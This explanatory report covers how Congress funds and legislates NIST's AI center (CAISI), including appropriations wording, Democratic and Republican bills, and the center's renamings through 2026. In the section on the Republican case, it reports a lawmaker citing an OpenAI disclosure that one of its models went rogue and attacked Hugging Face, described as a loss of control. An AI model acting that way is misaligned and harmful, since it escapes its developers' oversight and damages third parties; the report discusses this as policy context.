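Democrats will control the House when the new Congress meets in January 2027. They won at least 258 of its 435 seats in November, according to PBS News' *Democrats clinch a historic House majority of at least 258 seats* (2026). The House's FY2027 bill will expire when the old Congress ends unless lawmakers act on it first. A funding extension into February or March would let Democrats write the House's side of the final agreement. They would still need the Senate's consent and either the president's signature or enough votes to override a veto.

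Rosa DeLauro is in line to chair the full Appropriations Committee, as The Hill's *Democrats want to curb Trump’s power with House majority* (2026) reported before the election. Zoe Lofgren of California is seeking the chair of the House Science Committee, according to the committee's Democrats in *Ranking Member Lofgren Announces She Will Seek Chair of House Science Committee* (2026). That committee oversees most federal research, and FedScoop's *House Democrats plot to make Trump’s science cuts ‘more difficult’* (2026) described the administration's cuts as a main subject for it under Lofgren. But DeLauro's committee and its subcommittees will still handle the yearly budgets.

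Meng would be the usual choice to chair the CJS subcommittee, because a party's ranking member normally becomes chair when the party wins a majority. As of early December, there was no known announcement that she would. If she does, she will draft the House's figures for NIST, NSF and NASA, including how STRS is divided between NIST's laboratories and members' projects.

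## What Democrats said and did about CAISI

Meng's prepared remarks of June and September 2025 and April and May 2026 do not mention CAISI, under that name or as the AI Safety Institute, and neither does the dissent she signed with DeLauro. Meng mentioned AI only as one of the technologies that NIST helps to advance, and did not discuss how the government should test AI systems.

Meng's silence on CAISI in these documents doesn't establish that she was indifferent to it. As a ranking member, she could also have raised it in oral questions, written follow-ups, letters or private talks with the majority. Other Democrats, mostly on the House Science Committee, took public positions on the center, and in 2026 they worked with Republicans to make it permanent.

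### What House Republicans asked CAISI to do

In its Republican-written report on the FY2026 bill, the House Appropriations Committee recommended up to $10 million for CAISI to assess "the national security capabilities of frontier Chinese and U.S. AI systems", meaning the most advanced models in each country.

The committee told NIST to measure what the leading Chinese models could do, compare them with American models, estimate the gap between the two countries, and predict how Chinese AI might develop. It also wanted NIST to look for vulnerabilities in advanced models and assess Chinese attempts to exploit American models, which could include training a Chinese model on an American model's answers.

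Within 90 days of the bill becoming law, NIST was to report on the staff and resources it needed for this work. The report would go to the Appropriations Committee, the Energy and Commerce Committee and the select committee on competition with China. It would have given Meng's subcommittee the kind of detail she had complained to Lutnick about not receiving.

In a separate paragraph on safety, the committee directed NIST to continue developing voluntary standards and testing methods for "AI alignment, safety, and risk mitigation". Alignment means making an AI system pursue the goals people intend. The committee also told NIST to highlight the importance of testing models before release.

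These safety instructions applied to NIST as a whole, did not mention CAISI and came with no specific funding. The committee assigned the comparison with China to the center and left safety to the wider agency. But Republicans still addressed safety in this paragraph, which they wrote three months after Lutnick had removed the word from the center's name. DeLauro and Meng's dissent objected to neither paragraph.

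### The $10 million ceiling

The final FY2026 agreement set aside "no less than $55,000,000" for NIST's AI research and measurement work, as Federal Budget IQ quotes it. Up to $10 million of this was for CAISI "to advance AI research, standards, and testing". That purpose is broader than the House report's and does not mention China. However, a final agreement usually leaves in place committee instructions it does not contradict, so NIST probably still had to evaluate Chinese models.

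The agreement directed NIST to spend "no less than" $55 million on AI, including "up to" $10 million for CAISI. NIST could give CAISI nothing and still follow the instruction, but at least $45 million was to go to AI work outside the center.

The agreement requires approval for cuts to named programs, which gives CAISI some protection. But CAISI's funding is given as an "up to" figure, so there is no minimum to measure a cut against.

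Descriptions of the agreement often blur this distinction. MacKenzie's *Minibus Boosts Funding for Key Tech Agencies, Programs*, a statement for the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, said NIST's AI work would get "up to" $55 million, though the agreement sets that amount as a minimum. FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers* reported that the center received $10 million in FY2026 and in each of the two years before, but the agreement's wording establishes only that it could receive that much.

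The ceiling has not changed since FY2024, when Congress allowed NIST up to $10 million to set up the AI Safety Institute, although the institute has since been given a new name and mission under a new president. Ten million dollars is also small by NIST's standards. For comparison, the House report for FY2026 included $8 million for NIST to help train first responders to use drones.

### Two letters to Meng

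Outside groups twice asked Meng to support NIST's AI work. Public Knowledge (2025), a technology policy group, published a letter to Meng, Cole, DeLauro and Rogers dated 15 May 2025. The letter's 24 signatories included the AI company Anthropic and the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from advanced technology.

The coalition asked for an extra $47.7 million in STRS, NIST's laboratory account, for AI research, standards and testing. NIST had requested this amount in March 2024, under Biden. The signatories cited NIST's work running the AI Safety Institute and argued that the money would help prevent misuse of AI that could endanger public safety and national security. They said a cut of more than 10% to NIST's budget in FY2024 had made this work harder.

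Lutnick announced the institute's conversion 19 days later. Meng was among those who had recently received an appeal about the institute when Lutnick appeared before her subcommittee on 5 June.

Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) published a second letter to the same four appropriators, dated 21 April 2026. Its 26 signatories included the software company Workday, the center-left think tank Third Way and the Center for AI Safety Action Fund. They asked Congress to increase funding for NIST and CAISI but did not name a figure. They also described CAISI's $10 million as "allocated", which made it sound more secure than it was.

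By 2026 the coalition's argument had changed along with the center. The signatories still wrote about protecting the public from harm, but they also presented the money as a way to carry out Trump's AI Action Plan and "other Administration priorities". They did not ask Congress to restore the institute's old mission. The new emphasis was probably a response to Republican control of the White House and both chambers.

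Nine days after the second letter, Meng spoke at the subcommittee's FY2027 markup without mentioning AI. Advocates had asked her to support CAISI's funding, but the letter does not show that she agreed or took up the request in private.

### Democrats who wanted to write the center into law

Science Committee Democrats had been involved with the office from its first weeks. In December 2023, Zoe Lofgren, Haley Stevens of Michigan and Valerie Foushee of North Carolina joined three Republicans in writing to NIST's director about the new institute. One of the Republicans, Jay Obernolte of California, later led the effort to make the center permanent. Foushee's office presented the letter as a call for care in how NIST funded safety research (*Science Committee Leaders Stress Importance of Diligence in NIST AI Safety Research*, 2023).

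In April 2026, Ted Lieu of California offered a detailed Democratic plan in a House bill, the *American Leadership in AI Act* (2026). The bill kept the name Center for AI Standards and Innovation but restored safety to the center's purposes. The center would work on the "reliability, robustness, resilience, security, and safety" of AI systems.

Lieu's bill would also require NIST's director to support research on safety risks "across several timescales", including demonstrable risks. This is broader than the Commerce Department's instruction to concentrate on demonstrable risks, because it could also cover dangers that researchers expect from future systems. If the bill became law, a commerce secretary could not remove safety from the center's mission by announcement. The secretary would still have a good deal of freedom, since the bill permits but does not require most of the center's listed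 activities, such as evaluating models.

The bill would give no agency new regulatory power and would not require companies to share data with the center. Government agencies could not regulate companies using information those companies provided. The section would expire after six years. It would authorize $10 million for FY2027, no more than the existing ceiling.

Lieu's text is the clearest Democratic attempt in these documents to restore part of the institute's old mission. It also keeps much of Lutnick's model, including the new name and voluntary cooperation with industry.

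### The bipartisan bill and its amendments

Two months later, the House Science Committee took up a different bill, H.R. 9363, from Obernolte, Foushee and the committee's Republican chairman, Brian Babin of Texas. It would rename CAISI the Center for AI Security and Innovation and establish the center in law. The committee approved the bill 29 to 0 on 25 June 2026.

Lofgren (2026), in *Ranking Member Lofgren's Opening Statement at Full Committee Markup*, called the bill "critical legislation" and the center "a bipartisan initiative to measure risks of advanced AI systems". She did not criticize the 2025 conversion in that statement.

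Democrats tried to influence the center's work through amendments. The House Science Committee adopted three of theirs by voice vote:

- Bill Foster of Illinois added work on standards for AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with limited supervision.
- Foushee added research on explainability and interpretability, which aims to understand how models produce their answers.
- George Whitesides of California gave CAISI the task of assessing trends in autonomous AI research and development, in which AI systems do the work of improving AI.

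Foushee withdrew another amendment that would have added assessments of AI's safety for children. Judging by the committee's descriptions, none of the Democratic amendments tried to reverse the conversion or restore the old name. But the three that passed would expand the center's work well beyond the cyber, biological and chemical threats that the Commerce Department gave as examples in 2025.

In a release the next day, the Office of Rep. Valerie Foushee (2026) said she was proud to have advanced measures to improve the government's ability to test frontier AI.

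### The Republican case for a security center

Republicans on the committee mostly described the center in terms of security and competition. Babin told the House Science Committee that the bill supported the administration's goal of protecting critical infrastructure from cyberattacks while preserving American leadership in AI.

Obernolte's argument was closer to the concerns of AI safety researchers. At a hearing in July 2026, he brought up OpenAI's disclosure that one of its models had gone rogue and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. He called this a loss of control and said it "underscores the urgency of CAISI's mission".

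Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, told him at the same hearing that CAISI "can certainly benefit from more resources". Kratsios said the government struggled to recruit experts in testing AI because they could earn much more at private companies. He wanted an organization that could bring in talented people for temporary "tours of duty".

The parties differed less over the center's mission than the change of name suggests. Democrats supported a bill with "security" in the center's name, and the bill's Republican sponsor justified it with an example of developers losing control of an AI system.

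The broader legislation around the center may be more divisive, because a Democrat could support CAISI but oppose a bill that also overrides state AI laws. Obernolte had earlier announced plans to put CAISI into law through a Great American AI Act, MeriTalk reported. By June he was working with Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, on a draft that would combine the center with frontier model safety rules and override many state AI laws, according to Roll Call.

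Meng does not sit on the Science Committee, so she did not take part in its vote. The positions of Lofgren, Foushee and Lieu can't be taken as hers.

### Authorization and funding

H.R. 9363 would authorize $20 million a year for the center from FY2027 to FY2032, or $120 million in total. An authorization sets up a program and states how much Congress may provide for it, but Congress supplies the money separately, through the yearly bills that the Appropriations Committees write.

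If H.R. 9363 became law, Meng's subcommittee could recommend the full $20 million, keep the old ceiling or recommend no money. Lieu's bill makes the same limitation explicit by creating the center "subject to the availability of appropriations".

| Measure | Amount for the center | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| FY2024 agreement, extended through FY2025 | Up to $10 million a year | Ceiling on funding |
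| FY2026 agreement | Up to $10 million | Ceiling on funding |
| Lieu's bill | $10 million for FY2027 | Would authorize money |
| H.R. 9363 | $20 million a year, FY2027–FY2032 | Would authorize money |
| Obernolte's amendment to H.R. 9363 | $100 million a year | Withdrawn |

Obernolte said the $20 million was not enough for all the work his bill would give the center. He withdrew his $100 million amendment, saying nobody could yet know the right figure. He also withdrew a proposal to lift the limit on how many technical experts the center could hire.

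Babin said he supported a higher authorization and that even the proposed increases might be too small, but he did not want the amount to endanger the bill's progress. FedScoop reported that Lofgren would have voted for the $100 million. So the committee's leading Republicans and its senior Democrat all wanted to authorize more than the bill did.

The president requested a 17% cut to STRS for FY2026, which makes Kratsios's support less reassuring. A more generous authorization would do little for CAISI if STRS shrank and appropriators kept the $10 million ceiling.

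H.R. 9363 and Lieu's bill will also expire in January 2027 unless both chambers pass them first.

### FY2027 and the center's newest name

The House's FY2027 bill would put new pressure on the center's budget by cutting the money that CAISI shares with NIST's laboratories. According to House Appropriations Committee Democrats, the bill provides $725 million for STRS outside community projects, $119 million (about 14%) less than in FY2026.

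The committee sent the bill, *H.R. 8845* (2026), to the House on 15 May and put its instructions to agencies in a separate report. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Appropriations Bill, 2027* supports AI research at NIST to strengthen American competitiveness. Neither chamber's instructions are final, so CAISI's funding for the year is not settled.

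Lofgren has said that a Democratic majority should consider language for science agencies in general that is "more prescriptive on how money is spent", according to FedScoop. For CAISI, the next spending agreement could, for example, replace "up to" with "no less than", which would give the center a guaranteed minimum for the first time. The appropriators, including Meng, would have to negotiate that change.

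The office they would be funding has changed names again, from CAISI to CAISSI. *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026) reported that Trump ordered federal agencies in September 2026 to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", although some still use the older term. If H.R. 9363 passed in its June form, the office, founded in late 2023, would get a fourth name.

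The center's duties stayed almost the same under its new name, and it still assesses foreign systems. NIST's list of recent work includes an assessment of GLM-5.2, a model that the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026. House Republicans requested this kind of evaluation in their FY2026 report.

The center also continues to develop testing methods. On 24 November it requested comments on draft guidance for measuring "uplift", or how much an AI system improves people's ability to do a task, including a harmful one. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) is open for public comment until 22 February.
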